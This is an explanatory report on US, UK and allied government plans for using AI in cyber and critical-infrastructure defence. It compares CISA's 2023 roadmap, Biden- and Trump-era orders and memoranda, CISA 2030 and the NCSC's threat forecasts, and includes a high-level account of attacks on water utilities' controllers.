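# Government roadmaps for AI in cyber and critical infrastructure defence

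## Who publishes these plans and what they contain

Since 2023, security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and allied countries have published plans for using artificial intelligence (AI) to defend computer networks. Much of this planning concerns critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and communications. The plans are variously called roadmaps, strategies, directives, guidelines and inventories. These names matter because agencies may describe a tool they hope to have and one that already works in nearly the same words. Some plans are secret, particularly those for military and intelligence networks, so the public documents are an incomplete record.

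### Terms

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and switches. An intruder in a water company's OT can stop the water supply, whereas one in its billing system can steal customer records.

These documents use the term "AI" broadly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency of the United States, takes its definition from a 2020 act of Congress. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023) defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition covers both old spam filters and the newest chatbots, so readers need more detail to tell what sort of tool an agency means.

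Engineers train or design a purpose-built system for a single task, such as spotting abnormal network traffic. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a model that works through the many possible states of a power grid. In demonstration projects, it computed 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, Argonne's Duane Verner said in MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). This is the laboratory's own figure, and it measures only speed, not how often the model is right or whether it would help to stop an attack.

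A general model, usually a large language model, can do many tasks without being built for a particular one. A frontier model is a general model near the best performance of its time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a narrower official term, "covered frontier model", for a frontier model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified test. People outside government cannot tell from the order which models qualify.

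### Who is responsible for what

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its two main jobs are to help defend the networks of civilian federal agencies and to coordinate the protection of critical infrastructure across the country, most of which the federal government neither owns nor runs. President Biden confirmed the coordinating job in April 2024 in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). The memorandum makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for this coordination, acting through CISA's director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024).

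The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency called its "sector risk management agency". The Department of Energy leads for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water and wastewater, SecurityWeek reported when Biden signed the memorandum on critical infrastructure. The Treasury leads for financial services. CISA leads for many other sectors, including dams, communications, information technology, chemicals and nuclear sites, according to its *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat over Critical Infrastructure* describes the lead agencies as non-regulatory bodies that work with their sectors.

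Whether all of NSM-22 still applies is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* found it unclear whether the requirements would survive into the second Trump administration. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) shows that CISA's October 2026 strategy still includes the lead agencies, so they have survived at least on paper.

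The National Security Agency (NSA) secures classified and military systems and gathers signals intelligence. The June 2026 order gave it a new civilian role by having its director decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and the distribution of patches. A finance ministry is a surprising choice for that work, and Trump gave no reason for it in the order.

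One possible reason is the state of CISA. A week before the order, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported claims from unnamed sources that the agency lacked resources and leadership. Two of them said it had played a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic, and to similar models. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence by themselves, but the order is consistent with them. It lists CISA among the agencies that the Treasury and the NSA must consult, but doesn't give it the final say on the clearinghouse or on covered models.

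The agencies often publish together. In April 2026, for example, the EPA, the FBI, CISA and the NSA issued a joint advisory about attacks on drinking water and wastewater systems by groups with ties to Iran (EPA, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing cyber defence arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the public, companies and government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced AI models for the government and does not defend networks. Australia's counterpart to the NCSC is the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and Canada's is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment. All three countries place their public cyber agency within their signals intelligence service, whereas the United States keeps CISA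 and the NSA in separate departments.

These bodies also "co-seal" one another's guidance, meaning that several agencies sign one text. CISA listed this among its aims in 2023. A co-sealed document contains what all the signatories could accept, so it is a poor guide to any one agency's priorities.

### Four kinds of document

A roadmap sets out what an agency's leaders intend to do and contains very little about what they have funded. Most documents with "strategy" in the title are roadmaps in this sense. In 2023 CISA wrote that it "will explore" the testing and deployment of AI for cyber defence, without attaching funding or a deadline to the objective. It measured success in its own use of AI by the increase in responsible uses of AI tools across the agency's work, which can rise even if the tools stop no intrusions. CISA acknowledged in the same document that effectiveness is hard to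 measure. Its 2026 strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, does have a timetable, though the goals come before the measures of success. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026), the agency will begin a review of its services within 60 days, submit a plan with measures of success within 180 days, and report on progress within a year.

A directive is an order to officials to act, usually by a set date. In the June 2026 order, for example, Trump gave CISA 30 days to release directives that speed up the defence of civilian government systems and widen access to AI-enabled defensive tools. He gave the Treasury 30 days to form its clearinghouse and a group of agencies 60 days to devise the classified test. Named officials and dates are better evidence of priority than the verbs in a roadmap, but they don't show that anyone met the deadlines.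 Trump also made the whole order subject to available funding.

Directives also apply only to organisations under the issuer's authority. CISA's Binding Operational Directives, for example, bind civilian federal agencies but not a town's water company. A directive can still have influence beyond the agencies it binds. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said in Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) that the priorities in a forthcoming directive extended to all of the agency's work, especially on critical infrastructure. The June order requires little of AI companies. Developers may choose whether to show the government their models, and the text rules out reading the order as a licensing scheme.

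A later president can also revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's 2023 order on AI. CISA had based its roadmap partly on that order, and every page of the public copy is now stamped "archive".

Guidance is voluntary advice. In an alert published on 30 July 2026, CISA (2026) "urges" infrastructure operators to take certain control equipment off the internet. The alert is good evidence of what the agency's staff considered dangerous that week, but it doesn't show whether operators followed the advice. Voluntary advice has worked poorly enough that the Biden administration acknowledged the problem in NSM-22 and called for mandatory minimum requirements, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes.

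A use-case inventory is a published list of the AI systems that an agency uses or is developing. American inventories go back to an executive order of December 2020, in which Trump required federal agencies to list their uses of AI and share the lists with the public. Of the four, an inventory is the best source on what exists, as opposed to what someone intends. It has two large weaknesses. The 2020 order exempted national security systems, so the NSA's tools do not appear. The entries also vary widely in importance, so their number is a poor guide to how many important systems an agency has. CISA, for example, planned to list collaboration tools and office workflows alongside programmes for defending infrastructure.

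Since each kind of document is weak in its own way, the best sign of a real priority is an item that appears in several of them with growing commitment. For example, CISA said in its 2023 roadmap that it would explore using AI to find software flaws. By September 2025, CISA's web page *Artificial Intelligence* linked to a fact sheet on a completed pilot. In June 2026, Trump ordered the clearinghouse and told budget officials to look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". This sequence is strong evidence that the government wants such tools, but testing is needed to show how well they work.

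### Three meanings of "AI security"

CISA's roadmap divides AI security into three categories: the use of AI for cyber defence, the protection of AI systems, and the threat from attackers who use AI. A document with "AI", "critical infrastructure" and "CISA" in its title can cover only the second or third.

CISA gave examples of how AI could be used in defence in its published answers to questions about the roadmap. An AI tool might translate old software into memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a common class of flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. It might also read incoming threat reports and automate part of the paperwork on incidents.

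An August 2026 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is about protecting AI rather than using it for defence. The group wants the US government to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, as CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) first reported. It argues that other sectors now depend on AI companies and data centres, so a single attack could spread across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Someone searching for plans to defend a power station with AI would find the report by its keywords but get little from it.

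CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 concerns attackers who use AI. The agency had responded to numerous incidents involving frameworks that use large language models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA's view that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the attackers' methods or targets. CISA recommended conventional defences: fewer machines facing the internet, quicker patching of high-risk flaws, stronger logins, central logs and rehearsed response plans. The article's suggestion that defenders should use AI too came from an executive at Elastic, a company in the security market.

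CISA officials have divided the subject in different ways. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that Andersen also named three areas, but with the governance and data risks of AI in place of the attackers on the 2023 list. In GovCIO Media's *AI is Helping Secure Critical Infrastructure*, Martin Stanley, then CISA's branch chief for strategic technology, distinguished between how the agency can use AI, how infrastructure operators plan to use it, and how adversaries may use it. Stanley's version is useful because it treats operators separately. A utility that uses AI to schedule its pumps is using AI in infrastructure but not for defence, and it may have given attackers another system to target, a risk that CISA undertook to assess in 2023.

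### An attack on a water utility

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI from 27 July onwards. Two hacking groups with links to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, and some of the press also suspected Iran, but the FBI named no one in its public notice. State officials said drinking water remained safe.

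The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves according to a stored program. The steps below combine the agencies' reports on several incidents and include the points where a defensive AI tool could in principle act.

1. **The attacker finds a controller that answers over the public internet.** Often an operator, vendor or contractor has fitted a cellular modem to it for remote access. Such modems may be missing from the utility's records and from routine scans, as CISA warned in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems under attack in July, most commonly controllers wired directly to a modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). An AI tool could search invoices,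 maintenance notes and network records for equipment that nobody had listed.

2. **The attacker logs in.** Exposed controllers and factory-default passwords may have been enough in Minnesota, in the opinion of Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the data-storage company Everpure. If so, AI that hunts for software flaws would have made no difference, because the attackers needed no flaw. A system that learns normal traffic could flag a login from a strange address, provided that it receives the traffic. A modem wired straight to the controller bypasses the network on which such a system would normally listen.

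3. **The attacker changes the controller's password and network address.** The operators can no longer log in, and their screens lose contact with the equipment. Software could raise an alarm at this point, though a fixed rule that reports every password change would do it as well as a trained model.

4. **In related attacks, the intruder also tampers with the controller's program.** Mondaq's summary of CISA's wider advisory includes altered or deleted control logic, false readings on operators' displays, and disabled shutdowns and alarms. Learned models have more to offer here than at any earlier step. A model that knows how pump power, flow and tank level normally move together could flag a display that contradicts the other readings, if it has some source of readings that the attacker has not corrupted. Simpler checks also work. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting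 Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), at least one organisation found the changes after noticing discrepancies in its control logic across several sites.

5. **The physical process goes wrong.** Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some issued boil-water notices and ran their plants by hand. A general model could sort the flood of alarms and suggest an order of work to the staff. Giving it direct control of the pumps would be a much bigger step, since a mistaken command could cause the same flood as a hostile one.

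6. **The utility recovers.** Staff regain access to the controller and reload its program from a backup, if they have a good one. An AI assistant could help an inexperienced operator through the manufacturer's instructions, but it could not supply a missing backup.

In July, CISA advised taking controllers off the public internet, routing remote access through a secure gateway, replacing default passwords and keeping verified backups. None of this requires AI, and all of it would come before the steps where AI can help most. Trump's June order had nonetheless included local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks among those who should get help obtaining cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

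## What American agencies listed, from the 2023 roadmap to the 2026 strategy

CISA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2023, has five broad goals, which it calls "lines of effort", and 24 objectives beneath them. The agency's October 2026 strategy covers all of its work in ten pages and gives less space to its plans for AI. Between the two, President Biden and the Department of Homeland Security drew up their own lists, and President Trump has since revoked or replaced the most important of these.

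### CISA's 24 objectives

The table's last column puts each objective under one of CISA's three categories of AI security, or under "organisation" if it concerns meetings, policy or staff. These placements are this report's judgement, because CISA grouped the objectives by line of effort, shown by the first digit of each number.

| No. | What CISA undertook to do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Set up rules and oversight for its own use of AI | AI for defence |
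| 1.2 | Collect and rank possible uses in an inventory | AI for defence |
| 1.3 | Write an adoption strategy, create a secure testbed and set technical requirements for cybersecurity uses | AI for defence |
| 1.4 | Prepare to handle incidents that involve its own AI | Protecting AI |
| 1.5 | Explore ways to limit bias in its AI | AI for defence |
| 1.6 | Explore, test and deploy AI for cyber defence, including the detection of vulnerabilities | AI for defence |
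| 2.1 | Assess how AI could expose infrastructure to failures and attacks | Protecting AI |
| 2.2 | Consult infrastructure operators on the difficulties of adopting AI | Protecting AI |
| 2.3 | Check that tools for listing software components cover AI software | Protecting AI |
| 2.4 | Write guidance on buying, building and running secure AI | Protecting AI |
| 2.5 | Develop ways to test and harden AI, and record its flaws in the national vulnerability database | Protecting AI |
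| 2.6 | Extend its "secure by design" campaign to AI products | Protecting AI |
| 3.1 | Work with AI developers on security concerns | Protecting AI |
| 3.2 | Share information on AI-driven threats | Attackers' AI |
| 3.3 | Publish material on emerging risks and choose a method for assessing them | Attackers' AI |
| 4.1 | Support a common DHS approach to AI policy | Organisation |
| 4.2 | Attend meetings with other agencies | Organisation |
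| 4.3 | Develop positions on national AI policy | Organisation |
| 4.4 | Keep its policies in line with the rest of government | Organisation |
| 4.5 | Write and co-seal AI security guidance with allies | Protecting AI |
| 5.1 | Connect the AI experts it already employs | Organisation |
| 5.2 | Recruit interns, fellows and staff with AI expertise | Organisation |
| 5.3 | Train its workforce in AI | Organisation |
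| 5.4 | Cover law, ethics and policy in that training | Organisation |

Nine objectives concern the protection of AI systems, two concern attackers who use AI, eight are organisational, and five concern CISA's own use of AI. Four of those five are preparatory steps (rules, an inventory, an adoption strategy and a check for bias) that the agency would need for any AI tool, whether it detected intruders or sorted job applications.

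Objective 1.6 is the only one that specifies a task for a defensive tool. CISA proposed to explore AI for "detection of vulnerabilities in critical U.S. government software, systems, and networks" and to document the lessons. The objective covers detection but not repair, and it applies to the government's own systems, so a town's water company could expect advice about AI from this roadmap but no AI tools. In the glossary, CISA also wrote that it "actively leverages AI tools for threat detection, prevention, and vulnerability assessments", but it did not name the tools there.

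A few objectives are narrower than their titles, or different from them. In the title of objective 2.3, CISA promised to capture the breadth of AI systems across the federal government, but in the text it committed only to evaluating software that produces "bills of materials", which list a program's components. Objective 3.1 belongs to a line of effort about malicious use of AI, but CISA mainly promised to create JCDC.AI, a group within its forum for joint work with companies. The group was to focus on threats and flaws affecting AI systems, so the table counts the objective as protection of AI. CISA also said the group would explore planning between AI providers and infrastructure operators, which could have led to defensive tools.

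CISA's measure for the first line of effort was wider use of AI tools, even though one outcome it hoped for there was that its network defenders would deal with threats "before damaging intrusions occur". Its other measures were of the same sort:

- greater adherence to its guidance, for the second line of effort
- the number of publications and engagements, for the third
- the share of AI documents it wrote with partners, for the fourth
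- increased AI expertise among its staff, for the fifth

The agency called this approach "notional" and promised more specific measures in its annual operating plans.

A count of intrusions is hard to interpret, because a lower number can mean either that defences improved or that staff missed more. CISA could still have counted the flaws that an AI tool found and existing scanners had missed, and how many of those were then fixed.

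### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the order behind part of CISA's roadmap, on 30 October 2023. His instructions on infrastructure and cybersecurity went to several departments:

- Agencies that regulate infrastructure, together with the lead agency for each sector, had 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors and report to DHS. They were to repeat the exercise at least once a year.
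- The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks and other financial firms should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI.
- DHS had 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into its safety advice for infrastructure operators. White House officials were then to coordinate steps towards making that advice mandatory.
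- DHS was to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security in critical infrastructure.
- DHS and the Defense Department each had 180 days to complete a pilot in which AI helped to find and fix flaws in government software.

Biden also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, including tests of whether a model could help someone find and exploit software flaws.

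Only the pilots put AI to work for defenders, and objective 1.6 of the roadmap is evidently CISA's version of that task. Biden's order was firmer, setting a date and asking for repair as well as discovery and for a report on the flaws the pilots had found and fixed, while CISA committed only to exploring. The agency also took objective 2.1 from the order, in almost the same words, and as in the order, the subject is the danger that AI brings into infrastructure.

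### The DHS framework of November 2024

The advisory board helped produce the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS published in November 2024 as voluntary advice. DHS divided responsibility among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and public bodies. It advised cloud companies, for instance, to vet their suppliers and watch for abnormal activity in their data centres, and developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. It advised operators to maintain strong cybersecurity that takes account of AI, protect customers' data when adapting a model, and be open about where they use AI.

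DHS also sorted the risks into three categories. The first is attacks using AI, such as an automated break-in. The second is attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data used to train a grid operator's model. The third is failures of design and implementation, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a model might misjudge demand for electricity because its developers never tested it on a heatwave.

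The framework keeps CISA's 2023 categories for attackers' use of AI and attacks on AI, but replaces the category for defensive use of AI with one for design failures. This makes sense in a document about risk, but an operator who followed it exactly would learn how to adopt AI safely and very little about which AI to adopt for protection.

### NSM-25

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), known as NSM-25, to fulfil another instruction in the 2023 order. It deals mainly with national security systems, the military and intelligence networks that CISA's roadmap left out. Its cyber tasks are mostly tests of how AI could help an attacker.

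In the central task, set out in Section 3.3(f), Biden gave the NSA, through its AI Security Center, 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of models' capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests had to assess how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive operations, although the word "detect" could point to defence. Elsewhere, the section gave the Department of Energy similar work on nuclear and radiological risks. CISA got a single sentence, an instruction to keep applying guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST.

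That institute was responsible for the unclassified testing. It was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, covering offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous malicious behaviour. It would then send the results to the national security adviser and the developers.

Such tests are of some use to defenders, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the software's owner. A high score on the NSA's test would therefore have been a reason to use the model to check government code. The ability to write an attack program helps defenders less, since an owner who knows about a flaw mainly needs a patch. Biden told agencies to share their results with the institute within 30 days, but section 3.3(f) did not require anyone to turn them into defensive tools.

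The memorandum is far more specific about biology. Section 3.3(g)(ii) gave several departments 240 days to support efforts that use AI and high-performance computing for biosafety and biosecurity. The list covers:

- tools to screen chemical and biological research that scientists do on computers
- algorithms to screen orders for made-to-order DNA and other nucleic acids, so that a supplier can spot a request for part of a dangerous pathogen
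- highly reliable software on which to build new biotechnology
- screening of complete orders, or streams of data, from laboratories that customers operate remotely and from "biofoundries", which engineer organisms with automated equipment
- ways to reduce the risks, such as drugs and vaccines

Most of these biological tools are easy to picture. One, for example, screens DNA orders and gives a warning if a sequence matches something dangerous. The public text describes no cyber-defence task in that much detail, although it qualifies even the biological list with the phrase "as appropriate".

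The imbalance has a few possible causes. The 2023 order had already commissioned the pilots on software flaws, including one at the Defense Department, so Biden had less need to repeat the task. Companies also sold plenty of cyber-defence products by 2024, whereas the market for screening DNA orders was small. Some of the cyber work may also be in the classified annex, which the memorandum describes as covering sensitive issues that include "countering adversary use of AI". That phrase suggests work against hostile AI, but the annex could cover much else. Agencies had to report to the president each year on their tasks, including those in the annex, but Biden didn't require them to publish the reports.

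The inventories that NSM-25 required could also have been accurate and still missed much of the everyday defensive use of AI. Each agency had to list its "high-impact" uses every year and update its own head and the national security adviser, but it did not have to publish the list. A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, national security, civil liberties or safety. A program that cuts off part of a military network by itself might meet that test, but one that ranks alerts for a human analyst might not, in which case the agency could leave it out.

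NSM-25 also had a section on research into the security of AI itself. Biden told DHS, acting through CISA, and several other agencies to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems and to examine weaknesses that AI might create in critical infrastructure.

### What became of these documents

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had created the DHS advisory board, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reports that Trump soon told senior officials to end all the measures his predecessor had adopted to regulate advanced models. CISA's archiving of its roadmap is weaker evidence of a policy change, since the plan covered only 2023 and 2024.

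NSM-25 lasted longer, remaining in force for more than a year of Trump's second term. He signed its replacement in early June 2026, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) of the new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so the 2024 memorandum is no longer current American policy, including on the NSA's tests and the biosecurity tools.

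The administration's reasons, given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), were that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and fostered dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The text of NSM-25 only partly supports the complaint about suppliers. Biden had asked officials to simplify purchasing so that inexperienced contractors could compete and the government would have access to a wide range of systems. But he had also favoured buying general models jointly and sharing them across agencies, which could concentrate business in a few companies.

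Trump's memorandum has even less to say about defending networks with AI than Biden's did. Officials must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", but the memorandum does not list what those professionals should do with them. The cyber tasks that it does list are about protecting AI:

- The NSA and other agencies have 120 days to form partnerships that help willing companies to secure their technology. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better security for data centres. One stated concern is malicious "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.
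- Within the same period, intelligence and defence officials must write a joint strategy that sets basic security practices for AI across the national security agencies.
- They must also submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI.

Two other provisions could help cyber defenders indirectly. Agencies are to begin exchanging data and models for tasks they have in common, and the White House is to plan a test range for national security uses of AI, if there is money for it. A shared intrusion-detection model would fit the first provision, but the text doesn't mention one.

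The new memorandum has no counterpart to the list of biosecurity tools. Trump kept the NSA's testing of models for cyber capability, but put it in his June order, issued a few days before the memorandum. The duty to inventory AI uses could return through a new policy on AI in national security systems, which he requested within 90 days. He asked for the policy to include "implementation and reporting requirements" and told its drafters to follow the rules for ordinary government systems where appropriate. He also ordered a new classified annex by the same deadline, in early September 2026. The public record of US plans for AI on the government's most sensitive networks is thus no fuller than it was under Biden.

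One provision, which could affect cyber defence a good deal, requires officials to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that national security staff depend on. A supplier that withdrew a model during an attack would leave network defenders without a tool they rely on. The same rule may make it harder to buy from companies that insist on controlling how customers use their models.

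Commentators disagree about the direction of US policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption, while Klare sees the memorandum and the June order together as a turn toward caution. They disagree largely because they compare current policy with different starting points. Trump's memorandum emphasises removing barriers to deployment and is hastier than Biden's, but both June texts are more cautious than Trump's own 2025 policy, which gave technology companies a comparatively free hand.

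### The national cyber strategy of March 2026

CISA's current plans derive from Trump's *Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) describes it as a broad framework built on government coordination, private partnerships and investment in technology. The strategy emphasises deterring attackers and breaking up criminal networks by every available means, including offensive cyber operations, prosecutions and sanctions. In August, Trump announced that federal law enforcement agencies could work with private firms on cyber strikes against foreign groups that target the United States.

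The strategy's supporters make its case for AI more clearly than the strategy does. Federal News Network's commentary *The cyber strategy for America* (2026) argues that defence at human speed cannot keep up with attackers who use AI. It cites CISA's figures for 2025: more than 30,000 incidents triaged across government, over 2.6 billion malicious connections blocked on federal civilian networks, and 371 million blocked in critical infrastructure. People could not handle that much traffic by hand, but that doesn't mean CISA needs AI for it, because a simple list of known hostile addresses can block millions of connections.

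### CISA 2030

CISA published *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail* on 26 October 2026. Its three pillars, reflected in the title, are national cyber defence, the security of the most important infrastructure, and resilience when something fails. Nick Andersen, the acting director, promised to move from "passive defense" to an "aggressive, anticipatory" approach, in which the agency removes intruders from critical systems before they can do damage. CISA will also focus on infrastructure whose loss would do the most harm and give less priority to general preparation for all hazards, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

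CISA's strategy says the agency will lead national work to secure new technologies "including superintelligence and quantum computing", as Help Net Security paraphrases it. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, but MeriTalk's *DOJ CIO Nikki Collier on Fighting Cyber Threats at Machine Speed* explains that the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Collier, the Justice Department's chief information officer, wants "SI" to search security logs, which a small number of analysts in her department still do. CISA most likely also means AI in general, so the strategy is not evidence that the agency is planning for AI more capable than people.

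The comparison below sets the roadmap beside the 2026 strategy as Help Net Security, MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov describe it.

| Subject | Roadmap, 2023–2024 | CISA 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Explore AI for this in critical government systems | Guidance on software security, with no AI tool mentioned |
| Abnormal activity in operational technology | No objective | Help operators to detect it |
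| Alerts and urgent decisions | No objective | Invest in modern tools for both |
| New technology for defence | Inventory, testbed and adoption strategy | Assess it and deploy it rapidly |
| Protecting AI | Nine objectives | Lead national work on securing it |
| Bias, privacy and civil liberties | Part of the plans for CISA's own AI | Not mentioned |
| Measures of success | One for each line of effort, mostly counts of activity | Due within 180 days |

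CISA asks more of technology in its 2026 strategy than in its 2023 roadmap, but it is less clear how much of that technology should be AI. The best example is anomaly detection. It comes closer than any other defensive task in the strategy to what a power station or waterworks needs, and the 2023 roadmap had nothing like it. CISA leaves open whether anomaly detection and the tools for real-time alerts should use trained models or fixed rules. Where the agency names AI, it promises to lead the "assessment and deployment" of technologies that can improve infrastructure operations. That promise is broader than defence and could cover a program that schedules maintenance.

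The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) cites Utility Dive's view that the strategy gave AI and other emerging technologies little attention. CISA's work on software flaws had moved into orders, which carry more force than a strategy, so this doesn't mean the agency lost interest in AI. In June, Andersen told Federal News Network that the coming directive would ask people "to take a different approach to vulnerability management". The clearinghouse for flaws went to the Treasury. These changes left CISA with less to announce by October.

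The 2026 strategy drops bias and civil liberties, which is a change of emphasis. In 2023 CISA wanted a safety and ethics process in place as part of adoption, and it planned to test its models continuously afterwards. In 2026 it stresses speed, though it still undertakes to address the risks that new technologies introduce. The implementation plan, which CISA has promised by late April 2027, may show how it will weigh speed against risk. CISA has not said which of its services will lose resources to the new priorities. The first deadline, at 60 days, is only for starting the review.

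CISA has fewer staff than when it wrote the roadmap. It lost about a third of them in the first year of Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. The roadmap's fifth line of effort was to hire, train and retain people with AI expertise, but the agency's chief AI officer left in 2025, and Axios reported in May 2026 that nobody had replaced her. CISA was also not among the agencies that first received access to Mythos. Recruitment has since picked up. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers in June that CISA planned to recruit about 600 people over the following year, and Andersen said in September that at least 250 people had tentative job offers. Neither said how many would work on AI.

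## What British and allied agencies listed

Britain's main publications on AI and cyber attack before 2026 were two NCSC forecasts, issued in January 2024 and May 2025. Both covered attackers at length and defensive uses of AI only briefly. Britain published detailed plans for defensive AI in 2026, after frontier models had become good at finding software flaws. Australia gave more practical detail in guidance that Britain, Canada and New Zealand also signed.

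### The NCSC's forecasts

NCSC analysts draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. They state likelihoods using the "probability yardstick", a set of fixed terms shared by British government intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "unlikely" 25 to 35%, and "remote chance" 5% or less. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, which is more than the phrase suggests in everyday use.

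Fixed terms make it harder for an agency to reinterpret a forecast afterwards, but many of the judgements don't include a quantity. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks, and a rise of 1% would make that forecast correct. Outsiders also can't examine the classified evidence.

The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the two years from January 2024. The NCSC sorted attackers into three groups by skill and estimated how much AI would improve each group's abilities at each stage of an attack. It expected the largest gain in phishing and similar deception by novices, though from a low base, and little or no gain in lateral movement, when an intruder spreads from one machine to others. Only the best-resourced states had a realistic possibility of holding enough malware to train a model to write new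 kinds that could evade security filters.

Policy officials who introduced the assessment said defenders could use AI to detect and sort attacks and to recognise malicious emails. The analysts expected defensive AI to offset some of the threat but said more work was needed to learn how much. They assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and advised keeping that assumption under review, because a breakthrough could affect the discovery of unknown software flaws.

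Software flaws had moved to the centre by 7 May 2025, when the agency published the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. In 2024 the analysts had expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception. Now they judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI-assisted research into flaws and ways to exploit them. Their other main forecasts for the period to 2027 were:

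- **Almost certain:** attackers will get better at exploiting known flaws, and the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, already down to days, will shrink further.
- **Highly likely:** this will increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly to poorly secured operational technology.
- **Realistic possibility:** critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay as they are.
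- **Unlikely:** anyone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks.
- **Remote chance:** everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence.

The last forecast is the most useful for planning defences. The NCSC concluded from it that a "digital divide" was almost certain, with some organisations keeping up with attackers who use AI and a large proportion falling behind. On that view, the organisations that fall behind lack access to tools, so better tools alone would not close the gap.

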